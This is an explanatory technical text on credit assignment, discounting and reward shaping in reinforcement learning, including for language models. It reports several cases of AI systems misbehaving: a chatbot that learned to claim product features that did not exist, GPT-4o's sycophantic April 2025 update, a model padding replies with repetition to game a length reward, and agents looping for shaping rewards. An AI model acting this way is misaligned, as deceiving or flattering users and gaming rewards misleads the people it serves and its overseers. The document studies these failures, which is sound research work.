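VC-PPO makes two changes to PPO. Before the main training, the critic learns from the final results of replies written by a fixed policy. During training, the critic uses λ = 1, so the final reward reaches every token undiminished, while the policy keeps a λ below 1 to limit noise. With replies of up to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO solved 5.6% of the AIME problems and VC-PPO solved 41.9%. The policy still needed the lower λ. VC-PPO scored 41.3% with the policy's λ at 0.95 and 41.9% at 0.99, but 29.4% at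 1.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both changes and made the policy's λ depend on the length l of the reply:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05·l)

This formula gives a λ of 0.98 for a reply of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The reach of the trace, 1/(1−λ) tokens, is always 5% of the reply. The first token's direct share of the final reward is still only about two billionths at either length. The formula mostly helps tokens nearer the end, and the early ones still depend on the critic.

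VAPO scored 60 on the 2024 AIME, where ordinary PPO scored 5. It scored 11 without the critic's pretraining, 33 without the separate λ for the critic, and 45 without the length rule. When VAPO's seven changes were removed one at a time, the drops added up to 123 points, more than the total gain of 55, so they can't be read as separate contributions. They still suggest that much of the difficulty lay in assigning the final reward to the tokens that earned it. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) lists the critic's accuracy among the open questions about the method.

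Other methods, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), do without a critic. GRPO samples several replies to the same prompt and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Every token in a reply gets the same advantage, however far it is from the end, so delay does not weaken the signal. However, useful and pointless steps in the same reply get equal credit.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, argue that giving every token the same credit, as GRPO does, is especially unsuitable for agents that work over several turns, such as those searching a web shop, because the turns contribute unequally to the result. Their GRPO runs often collapsed. They returned to PPO with a critic and treated each reply as a single action. This shortens the delay, counted in actions, without changing the task. With λ = 0.95, a reward ten turns later keeps 60% of its direct weight,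 even if those turns contain thousands of tokens.

### Actions that merely came before the reward

An agent might pass a key early in an episode and pick it up at random half the time. Soon afterwards it looks left or right, also at random, which has no effect. Two hundred steps later it reaches a door and gets a reward of 1 if it has the key. A method that gives every action in an episode the same advantage will reinforce both picking up the key and looking left whenever both occur in a rewarded episode.

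Over many episodes the mistake averages out, because the agent looks left just as often in episodes that fail. But training uses a limited number of episodes, so an agent can acquire pointless habits by luck and keep them. If looking left happens to be more common in the successful episodes, training makes it more likely, and later training has no systematic tendency to reverse this because looking left doesn't reduce the reward.

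The psychologist B. F. Skinner reported something similar in 1948. He fed hungry pigeons at regular intervals whatever they did, and most of them developed rituals such as turning in circles. In 1971 John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag disputed his explanation, arguing that much of this behavior was just what pigeons do while they wait for food.

Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues proposed in 2019, tackles the problem by asking how much an outcome reveals about an earlier action. One version multiplies the return by

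1 − π(a | s)/h(a | s, Z)

where π is the probability that the policy gave the action beforehand, and h is the probability that the agent took it, given that the episode ended with return Z. In the example, every rewarded run includes the key, so h is 1 and picking up the key gets credit of 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.5. The agent looked left in half of the rewarded runs, so h is 0.5 and looking left gets exactly zero. In practice a network has to learn h from limited data, and it can mistake coincidences for causes too.

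RUDDER, a method from Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2018), changes when the reward arrives. A network predicts the episode's final return after each step, and the agent gets the change in this prediction as its reward. In the example, the prediction jumps from 0.5 to 1 when the agent picks up the key, so 0.5 of the reward arrives there instead of at the door. The total reward for the episode stays the same, and so do the best policies. The improvement on Atari games was clearest in those with long delays. RUDDER has the same weakness as hindsight credit assignment, because its network may respond to events that preceded success only by coincidence.

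Temporal value transport, from Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), relies on the agent's memory to assign credit. In one of their tasks, the agent could look for a coloured square in a first room, where it earned nothing. It then spent half a minute collecting apples for small rewards, and finally had to pick the matching colour for a larger one. When the agent's memory strongly retrieved the earlier moment, the training system added the value predicted at retrieval to the earlier moment's reward. Looking at the square therefore got credit directly, without the signal having to pass back through the apple-collecting period. The method works only if the agent retrieves the right memory. Designers who know which steps matter can also reward intermediate progress, although this has its own risks.

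Even perfect credit assignment doesn't determine what an agent will pursue. In the maze with the keys and chests, training correctly assigned credit to picking up keys, but the agent still came to collect keys it didn't need.

### Feedback given before the consequences

All these methods assume that the reward, however late, reflects what happened. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people often judge a reply right after reading it. If the reply is advice, they have to guess how following it would turn out, and the reply itself can influence their guess.

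Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with chatbots that advised customers. Each customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and was choosing among three products, such as televisions. The chatbot could see the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. The researchers scored the outcome as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the customer bought a product that failed the requirement. If the product met the requirement, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

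A large language model played the customers in training. In one condition, it compared conversations right after they ended. In the other, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it first learned whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. With PPO and immediate feedback, the simulated customers' ratings rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average outcome fell to −0.71 because the chatbot had learned to claim features that the products didn't have. With hindsight, the ratings were lower, at 0.41, but the average outcome was higher, at 0.18.

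The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots. They trained both chatbots with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies and doesn't need a separate reward model.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
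| Average outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings right after the conversation barely differed, so anyone who collected only those would have concluded that the chatbots were about equally good. The participants were shopping for products that met requirements the researchers had given them, and the chatbots' answers were written in advance, so the exact numbers may not carry over to real customers.

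Raising γ would not have solved this problem. A high γ preserves the weight of late rewards, but when feedback is immediate, the reward never reflects the bad purchase. Hindsight works by giving the evaluator information about the outcome. The chatbot can raise a customer's hopes for a television, but it can't change the television's resolution. The simulated outcome doesn't have to be very accurate. When the researchers used the small chatbot's original model to simulate the outcomes, the average score was still 0.12.

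How long evaluators should wait depends on how long the consequences last. Liang and colleagues prove that if evaluators see N steps of consequences, the difference in utility they observe between two policies is off by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ · (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor in the user's own utility, and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps and about 0.05 after 50. At γ = 0.99, it is still about 60 after 50 steps. For advice about a career or a medical treatment, the wait could be years. This makes simulation attractive, but simulated outcomes would also be hardest to trust in these cases.

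### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem may have affected ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

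OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. Users often press these right after reading, when an agreeable answer may please them more than a useful one. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

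The tests before the launch had a similar weakness. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model based on the users' response. Trial users who judge a model by their impression of its replies can easily miss a fault that makes those replies more pleasant.

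This is weaker evidence than the shopping experiment. The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the model's information, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison that isolated the thumbs signal. It called its diagnosis an early assessment. As part of the remedy, it said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. People would then see more of the consequences before judging, although someone who acts on flattering advice may never learn that better advice was available.

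## Discounting in the training of language models

Most recipes for training language models with reinforcement learning set the discount factor γ to 1, so a reward at the end of a long reply counts in full for the first word. Researchers who lowered γ got results that seem to conflict. One model learned an efficient search strategy, others became worse at long tasks, and still others gave equally accurate answers in fewer words.

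### Tokens, turns and attempts

Before choosing γ, researchers have to decide what counts as a step for a language model. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) describe three options in *GEM*, a collection of training environments for language-model agents. If each token is an action, an episode has thousands of steps. If each response is an action, a game of thirty moves has thirty steps, but a maths problem with one reply has only one, so γ has no effect. If the whole interaction is one action, γ again has no effect. When a model gets several tries at a task, researchers can also discount from one attempt to the next.

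The same γ has very different effects in these cases. The table shows the fraction of a final reward's weight that remains at the first step.

| Unit of delay | Example | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A reply of 4,000 tokens | 1.8% | practically nothing | practically nothing |
| Turn | A task of 30 turns | 97% | 75% | 5% |
| Attempt | Three attempts | 99.8% | 98% | 81% |

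There are good reasons to choose γ = 1. Episodes end, so the return is finite without discounting. If the only reward is 1 for a correct answer, the expected undiscounted return is the model's chance of being right, which is usually what the designers measure. Discounting per token would also leave the early reasoning with almost no credit. GRPO normally applies one advantage to the whole interaction, which amounts to setting γ to 1.

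But a solution in five turns then has the same return as one in fifty, so training doesn't reward the model for finishing quickly. Liu and colleagues note that researchers who use GRPO and want efficient agents adjust the maximum number of turns instead. This limit works like an abrupt discount that gives rewards full weight up to the last permitted turn and none after it.

### A length reward and its loophole

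Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on long solutions written by a stronger model, then trained it on problems from American high-school maths competitions. In their first runs, the only reward was 1 for a correct answer. The replies still grew until many hit the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell because the model ran out of room before answering.

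To control the length, the researchers introduced a reward that still came once, at the end, but depended on the reply's length L as well as its correctness:

reward = r_L + ½(r₀ − r_L)(1 + cos(πL/L_max))

Here r₀ is the reward for a reply of zero length and r_L is the reward for one that reaches the limit L_max. Correct and wrong answers have separate values of r₀ and r_L, and a reply that reaches the limit gets its own penalty. In one version, the reward for a correct answer fell from 10 for a very short reply to 9 for a very long one, while the reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0. This gives the model an incentive to be brief when it can solve the problem and to keep thinking when it can't.

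This made training steadier and improved the scores. But in that version a wrong answer loses 8.5 points if the reply is a quarter of the maximum length and only 1.5 if it is three quarters. A model that can't solve a problem can therefore gain 7 points by extending its reply from the first length to the second, whatever it adds. After enough training, the model began to pad its replies to hard questions with repetition. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which the researchers took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. The problem was worst when accuracy was low, because extra length reduces the penalty for wrong answers.

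This was reward hacking, though it looks like compulsive repetition. The model received one reward per reply, not one per repeated phrase, and the repeated text served as padding. Any other padding of the same length would have earned the same reward.

Yeo and colleagues countered repetition with a penalty. A program scans the reply for runs of N tokens that have already appeared and gives every token in a repeated run a negative reward. With the penalty, the model wrote shorter replies and did better on the tests.

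### A separate discount for each reward

The model now had two rewards that differed in timing. The repetition penalty falls on the very tokens that cause it, while a correct answer may depend on a step thousands of tokens earlier. If γ is 1, a penalty at token 5,000 also counts against token 1, which probably had little to do with it. The researchers therefore gave each reward its own discount factor:

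Âₜ = Σₘ Σₗ (γₘ)ˡ · rₘ,ₜ₊ₗ − V(sₜ)

The index m denotes the kind of reward, and l indexes the tokens still to come. The trace parameter λ is 1, so only the discount factors limit how far back a reward reaches. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of competition problems (MATH-500 and AIME), a set of questions about theorems in maths and science, and a general exam.

| γ for correctness | γ for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
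|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

For the repetition penalty, a γ of 0.999 was best on three of the four tests, though the gains over a γ of 1 were small. A γ of 0.99 beat a γ of 1 only on MATH-500.

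Discounting the correctness reward did much more harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, the model scored lower on all four tests than it had before reinforcement learning began. It also used "alternatively" more often, because it kept dropping one approach for another. In one sample, the problem concerned a quadratic function p for which p(p(x)) = x has four real solutions. The model's output moved from the points that p leaves unchanged to whether p could be inverted, and then to whether to solve p(p(x)) − x = 0 directly. The model dropped this last idea too, because it seemed complicated.

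Yeo and colleagues hypothesize that discounting gave useful intermediate steps too little credit. With a discount factor of 0.99, a step 500 tokens before the answer keeps only 0.7% of the reward's weight, so training mostly reinforces whatever comes just before the answer. They call the result short-term thinking. The hypothesis fits the scores well, but the frequency of "alternatively" is a poor measure of good exploration, because it fell when the model padded its replies and rose when the model gave up too soon.

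### Learning to search quickly

Hurrying is useful when the fastest solution is also the best one. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to guess a hidden number from 1 to 50. After each guess, the model received feedback on whether the hidden number was higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which always guesses the middle of the remaining range and never needs more than six guesses. The researchers used a version of REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that can compute a separate return for each turn and so works with any γ.

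Agents trained with a smaller γ took fewer turns, approaching 5.6, the base-2 logarithm of 50, which the researchers treat as the optimum. At γ = 0.9, finding the number on the fifth guess is worth 0.66 at the start of the game, and finding it on the tenth is worth 0.39. At γ = 0.999, the values are 0.996 and 0.991, so training only weakly favors the faster game.

In a sample game, the agent trained with γ = 0.9 guessed 25, 12, 18, 21 and 23, then correctly concluded that the number was 22. The agent trained with γ = 0.999 repeated a guess and used all ten guesses without finding the number. Liu and colleagues say it lacked an incentive to finish early, but that can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that never finds the number loses the reward at any γ. The stronger discount may have helped mainly by giving a clearer signal during training about which strategies were good.

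### Paying for exploration

An agent that gets several attempts can afford to use the first one to look around. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, built this into a training method called LaMer. A model, Qwen3-4B, gets up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure it writes a reflection, which it can read during the next attempt along with a record of its earlier moves. The return for an action in attempt n includes the rewards of later attempts:

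G = gₙ + γ_traj · gₙ₊₁ + γ_traj² · gₙ₊₂ + …

Here gₙ is the return from that action to the end of the current attempt, and the later terms are the returns of whole attempts. The discount factor γ_traj applies between attempts.

Suppose an agent has two attempts. If it plays safe, it has a 50% chance of success each time and learns nothing from a failure. If it explores, it has a 30% chance on the first attempt, but a failure raises its chance on the second to 90%. Playing safe is worth 0.5 + 0.25γ_traj and exploring is worth 0.3 + 0.63γ_traj, so exploring is better when γ_traj is above about 0.53.

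In the experiments, a γ_traj of about 0.6 worked best for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and for Webshop, a simulated online shop. About 0.9 worked best for Minesweeper. The researchers suggest that Minesweeper rewards strategic exploration, which is plausible because the mines are hidden. But Webshop also hides information, so it is hard to predict the best value from the type of task alone.

The success rates reflect this trade-off. In Minesweeper, LaMer solved fewer boards than the best ordinary reinforcement learning method on the first attempt (44% against 52%) but more within three attempts (74% against 55%). Webshop showed the same pattern. The discount doesn't account for all of the improvement, because LaMer also trained the model to write and use reflections. Without reflections, its success rate on Sokoban within three attempts fell from 56% to 35%, below the ordinary method's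 44%.

Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, used a discount to decide when exploring is worthwhile within a single attempt. Their agents operate phones and computers, shop online and do household tasks in a text world. An agent can try an action, see what happens and go back. Its exploration reward is the larger of two quantities:

max{ q(memory), γ² · q(memory + new observation) }

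A learned model, q, estimates how useful the agent's plan and memory are for completing the task. The factor is γ² because exploring takes at least two steps, one to see something new and one to make use of it. With γ at the researchers' usual setting of 0.9, an observation has to raise q by more than 23% to outweigh this discount. At 0.5 it would have to more than quadruple q, and at 1 any improvement would be enough.

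The experiment varied γ from 0.5 to 1. Higher values generally led to more exploration, but when γ was too high, the agents gathered irrelevant information, which made their decisions worse. With discounting, exploration added at most ten steps to the average task. The same γ also appears in the agent's main objective, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect on the exploration reward.

Discounting can also suppress useful exploration by accident. An agent that looks around before acting takes longer to reach the final reward, so its exploratory move has a lower discounted return than acting at once. When Hua and colleagues compared both kinds of move in the same group, exploration and performance first increased and then collapsed. They avoided this by comparing only moves that agents made after the same number of earlier visits to a state.

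### The length tax

In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested discounting on longer tasks. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent carries out a user's requests in up to 50 turns. Their method rewards measurable progress as well as final success. Part of each turn's credit is the return from that turn onward, which they calculated with γ = 0.95 and with γ = 1 to compare the two. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs, with ordinary GRPO for comparison.

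| Model size (parameters) | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5 | 71.5 | 66.3 |
| 9 billion | 68.2 | 78.2 | 72.8 |
| 35 billion | 65.1 | 78.7 | 75.0 |

Removing the discount raised completion by about 3, 10 and 13 points. With γ at 0.95, the two larger models did worse than with GRPO, which doesn't use the progress measure. The discounted runs of the largest model varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7 points, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain. But the researchers found a similar pattern with GiGPO, another method that gives credit to individual steps. Raising its γ from 0.95 to 1 made almost no difference to the smallest model and improved the others by about 6 and 17 points.

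They attribute the loss to what they call a length tax. Suppose an agent adds a turn that leaves the task's state unchanged, such as looking something up. Every later reward then arrives one turn later, so its discounted value at each earlier turn falls by a fraction 1 − γ, which is 5% at γ = 0.95. The tax is the same whether the extra turn was a waste of time or a necessary check. At this discount factor, the first turn of an eight-turn solution gets 70% of the final reward's weight, compared with 46% for a sixteen-turn solution.

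During training, the model made eight attempts at each task. When all eight succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of cases with γ = 0.95, but in only 5% to 16% of cases when the researchers recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1.

| Task difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
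| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

On hard tasks, the discounted model used about a quarter fewer turns and succeeded half as often. On easy tasks, discounting barely affected the smallest model, but the 9-billion-parameter model lost more than 6 points, although Ma and colleagues describe these tasks as almost unaffected.

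The experiment is an imperfect test of discounting because the other part of each turn's credit, which compares whole attempts, stayed undiscounted. The model therefore learned from two objectives that partly conflicted, and a single discounted objective might have done less damage.

### Shorter reasoning at the same accuracy

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, and then trained with GRPO. Their method also shows that GRPO can include a discount if it is already in the score.

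| Model | Test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K (school maths) | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

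Their theoretical argument uses Blackwell optimality. If a model answers correctly with probability p, and its correct replies have an average length of L tokens, the discounted return is approximately

p · (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

When γ is close enough to 1, the second factor is close to 1 whatever the length, so the optimal policy has the highest p. A policy that is optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1 therefore maximises accuracy, and minimises length only among equally accurate policies.

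How close γ must be to 1 for the model to favor the more accurate way of reasoning depends on the alternatives. Suppose one way takes 400 tokens and is right 90% of the time, and another takes 200 tokens and is right 80% of the time. Their expected returns are 0.9γ⁴⁰⁰ and 0.8γ²⁰⁰, so the more accurate one has the higher return only if γ is above about 0.9994. At 0.999, the shorter one has the higher return, even though it is 10 percentage points less accurate.

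The researchers discounted only the reasoning, because discounting the whole reply lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 point. When the whole reply was discounted, the model sometimes left out formatting that the checking program needed or dropped zeros from long numbers. The researchers also penalised large changes to the policy, because a model that shortens its replies too quickly can lose its ability to reason. Since short replies give the model less text to learn from, the researchers adjusted the number of replies where necessary to keep the total amount of text comparable.

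### How the results fit together

The results disagree partly because the teams chose γ differently. Ayoub and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that gave the shortest replies without lowering accuracy in training. This selection made equal accuracy on the tests more likely, though the result is still real. Lowering γ further could reduce accuracy for a small model on GSM8K. They therefore showed that some γ below 1 is harmless for these tasks and that designers can find it by trial. Ma and colleagues tried only 0.95, the default in GiGPO, and 1. A value such as 0.995 might have done little harm.

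The length of the solutions also matters. As a rough guide, (1 − γ) times the number of steps should be well below 1 if accuracy is to come first. For the hard AppWorld tasks, this product is 0.05 × 31, or about 1.6. For a maths reply of 4,000 tokens, it is 4 at γ = 0.999 and 40 at γ = 0.99, so the damage that Yeo and colleagues found is unsurprising.

Tasks also differ in how much a model can leave out. A school maths problem may need only a few lines of working, so much of a 218-token reply can be cut. In the number game, the shortest strategy is best. In AppWorld, an agent may have to look up several facts before it can act, and a discount penalises those turns along with the useless ones.

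The teams also applied γ differently. Ayoub and colleagues scaled the reward for the entire reply, so every token in it got the same credit. In the per-token method of Yeo and colleagues, a token at position t in a reply of K tokens gets γᴷ⁻ᵗ of the final reward, and early tokens get almost nothing. The per-token method is the usual one, but it omits a factor of γᵗ that the exact gradient of the discounted return applies to the update at step t. Including that factor would give every token the same weight, since γᵗ × γᴷ⁻ᵗ = γᴷ. The usual method therefore shifts credit towards the end of the reply as well as favouring short replies, and it could make a model abandon promising ideas even if all its replies had the same length.

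### Haste as a habit

Discounting may teach a model to judge what each task needs and hurry only where that helps, or it may teach a more general disposition to hurry, even where this makes the model fail. One of the ProCredit experiments helps to distinguish these possibilities. Ma and colleagues applied the discount only when all eight attempts at a task had succeeded, so it never made a short failure look better than a long success. This is close to the rule that Ayoub and colleagues' theory recommends, which uses length as a tie-breaker.

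The 9-billion-parameter model still came to use fewer turns on hard tasks, with its average falling from 31.2 to 28.1, and its success rate on them fell from 19.4% to 15.4%. It seems to have learned to use fewer turns on tasks it could already do, and then did the same on tasks that needed more work. The smallest model barely changed, however, so the evidence that this happens generally is limited.

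A model can learn to persist out of habit in the same way. Yeo and colleagues trained a model without a discount and rewarded it only for correctness, and its replies grew until they reached the length limit. A γ of 1 avoids penalizing long work, but it also gives the model no incentive to finish sooner.

Exploration has also carried over to new tasks. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of household task in a text world and tested them on two others. Agents trained with LaMer succeeded on 81% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58% for agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. But the test compared two whole training methods, and the researchers didn't repeat it with different values of γ_traj.

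None of these experiments tested whether a model trained with a low γ becomes short-sighted in other ways, for example by recommending quick fixes to users who would benefit from a slower solution. A model could prefer to finish its own tasks quickly without favoring quick results in its advice. The experiments also did not test whether the hasty models would slow down if a user asked them to. Those that varied γ used fairly small models, with at most 35 billion parameters, and in AppWorld the harm from discounting grew with model size.

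## Reward shaping: paying for progress without paying for loops

A discount gives an agent a reason to finish sooner, but it doesn't help an agent that has never finished. If a task takes ten correct moves in a row and the agent picks each move at random from four choices, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. Until it succeeds, every return is zero, so training has nothing to reinforce. GRPO has the same problem with language models, because when every attempt at a task fails, every advantage is zero.

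Designers therefore often add rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. If each correct move earned a small reward, the random agent would get its first one after about four attempts. But the extra rewards also count towards the return, so an agent may earn more by collecting them than by finishing the task.

### A bicycle and a boat

An early example is Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 paper, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which an agent had to learn both to balance on a simulated bicycle and to ride it to a particular place. At first, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a talk on a later paper of the same name.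 It earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and was not penalised on the way back. A perfect circle centred on the goal, as later retellings often describe it, would have earned little because the agent would never have got any closer.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of a football-playing robot with a similar problem. The robot earned a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

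The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for completing it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to reach them just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

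The loop depended on the targets coming back. If each target had given points only once, the agent could have scored just three hits in the lagoon before having to move on. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. This fairly describes how the targets worked, but fixing them alone would not have been enough, because the score had no separate reward for finishing the race. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would go with a good race.

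### Paying for a change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to the form of the extra reward, and gave a form that avoids them. The designer first gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. In a navigation task, this could be higher the closer the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it gets an extra reward of

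F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see the effect on the return, add up the extra rewards with the usual discounting:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = −Φ(s₀) + [γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The agent receives a state's potential when it arrives and gives it back, at the same weight, when it leaves, so the potentials of all states after the first cancel. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential, remains. The agent can't change where it started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

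The same holds for single actions. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The subtracted term is the same for every action, so it can't affect which action is best. The value of the state also falls by Φ(s), so the true advantages don't change.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Any other kind of change, except rescaling the original reward, may make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who knows the environment well can still use other forms safely. For example, a bonus that the agent can collect only once can't support an endless loop.

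### A loop of four squares

For example, an agent might move around a ring of four squares, A, B, C and D, with potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 1. If the designers give it a reward of 1 for each step to a higher potential and nothing for a step down, it earns 2 per lap and, like the bicycle, is rewarded for going in circles.

With potential-based shaping and γ = 1, the four steps give +1, +1, −1 and −1, so a lap earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, they give 0.9, 0.8, −1.1 and −1. These add up to −0.4, but the return also discounts the later ones:

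0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × (−1.1) + 0.729 × (−1) = 0

A lap that starts at B totals −0.34, and circling from B forever totals −1. Every other endless route from B, including standing still, also totals −1 because the agent starts with a potential of 1, so the −1 is not a penalty for circling.

Suppose the agent can also step from C to a goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Under the first rule, continuing to circle is worth 4.5 at γ = 0.9, so the agent goes to the goal, but 49.5 at γ = 0.99, so it keeps circling. As with the button and the prize, a more patient agent is more attracted to small rewards that never stop. With potential-based shaping, and a potential of 0 at the goal, the shaping rewards from C total −2 whether the agent goes to the goal or circles forever. The agent therefore goes to the goal at any γ above 0, however small the reward there.

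A third rule is to reward the agent at every step with the potential of the square it is on. The table compares the three rules without discounting.

| What earns the extra reward | One lap from A | Four steps standing still at C |
|---|---|---|
| Being on a square with a high potential | 4 | 8 |
| Each step up, with no charge for steps down | 2 | 0 |
| The change in potential, up or down | 0 | 0 |

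Under the first rule, the agent learns to get to C and stay there, while under the second it learns to leave C so that it can climb again. The third rule gives it no reason to do either, so what it learns depends on the task's own reward. Rewarding an agent for being in a good state suits the thermostat, but not a task in which the good state is only a step toward the goal.

The γ in the formula has to match the one the agent uses. If designers gave the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), to an agent that discounts at 0.9, circling from A would earn 1.05 in total, and walking to C and standing there would earn 1.9. The plain difference equals F + (1 − γ)Φ(s′), so the mismatch adds a small reward for being in states with high potential.

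### Means treated as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much harm a small reward for being in a useful state can do. Its example has three states. The goal state gives a large reward, M, but to reach it the agent must pass through an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From the goal, the agent returns to a common state, where the reward is 0 and it usually has to wait a long time before it can try again.

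Suppose M is 20 and the wait averages 100 steps. A full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designers mistakenly set the reward for the intermediate state to 1 instead of −1, because that state leads to the goal. A full cycle now earns about 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The agent stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

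They prove a more general version for this three-state problem. Let r be the true reward of a state and V its value under the best policy, and let the agent train on a mixture:

(1 − β)r + βV

For any β above zero, however small, there are values of M and the waiting time for which the best policy for the mixture gets −1 per step. The problem arises because the agent can't return to the rewarding state often but can stay indefinitely in a state that is valuable only for what it leads to.

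Such mixtures can arise when a system learns its reward function from people's choices. Someone who compares two short clips of an agent will sensibly prefer the one that ends in a more promising position. The standard method assumes that people compare only the rewards within the clips, so it counts a promising final position as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons of single moves made this way, the learned reward is V plus a constant. In the three-state problem with a 100-step wait, any M above about 1.01 then leads to the worst result. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

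In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues point out that the learned reward was high as the agent moved up the ladder, and that finishing the level would have ended all further reward. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that is rewarded when patients resist a compulsion for short periods. A cured patient would need no more sessions, so the therapist could get more reward by repeating the short exercises forever. They say that their exact definition of a mixture is probably too strict for real cases.

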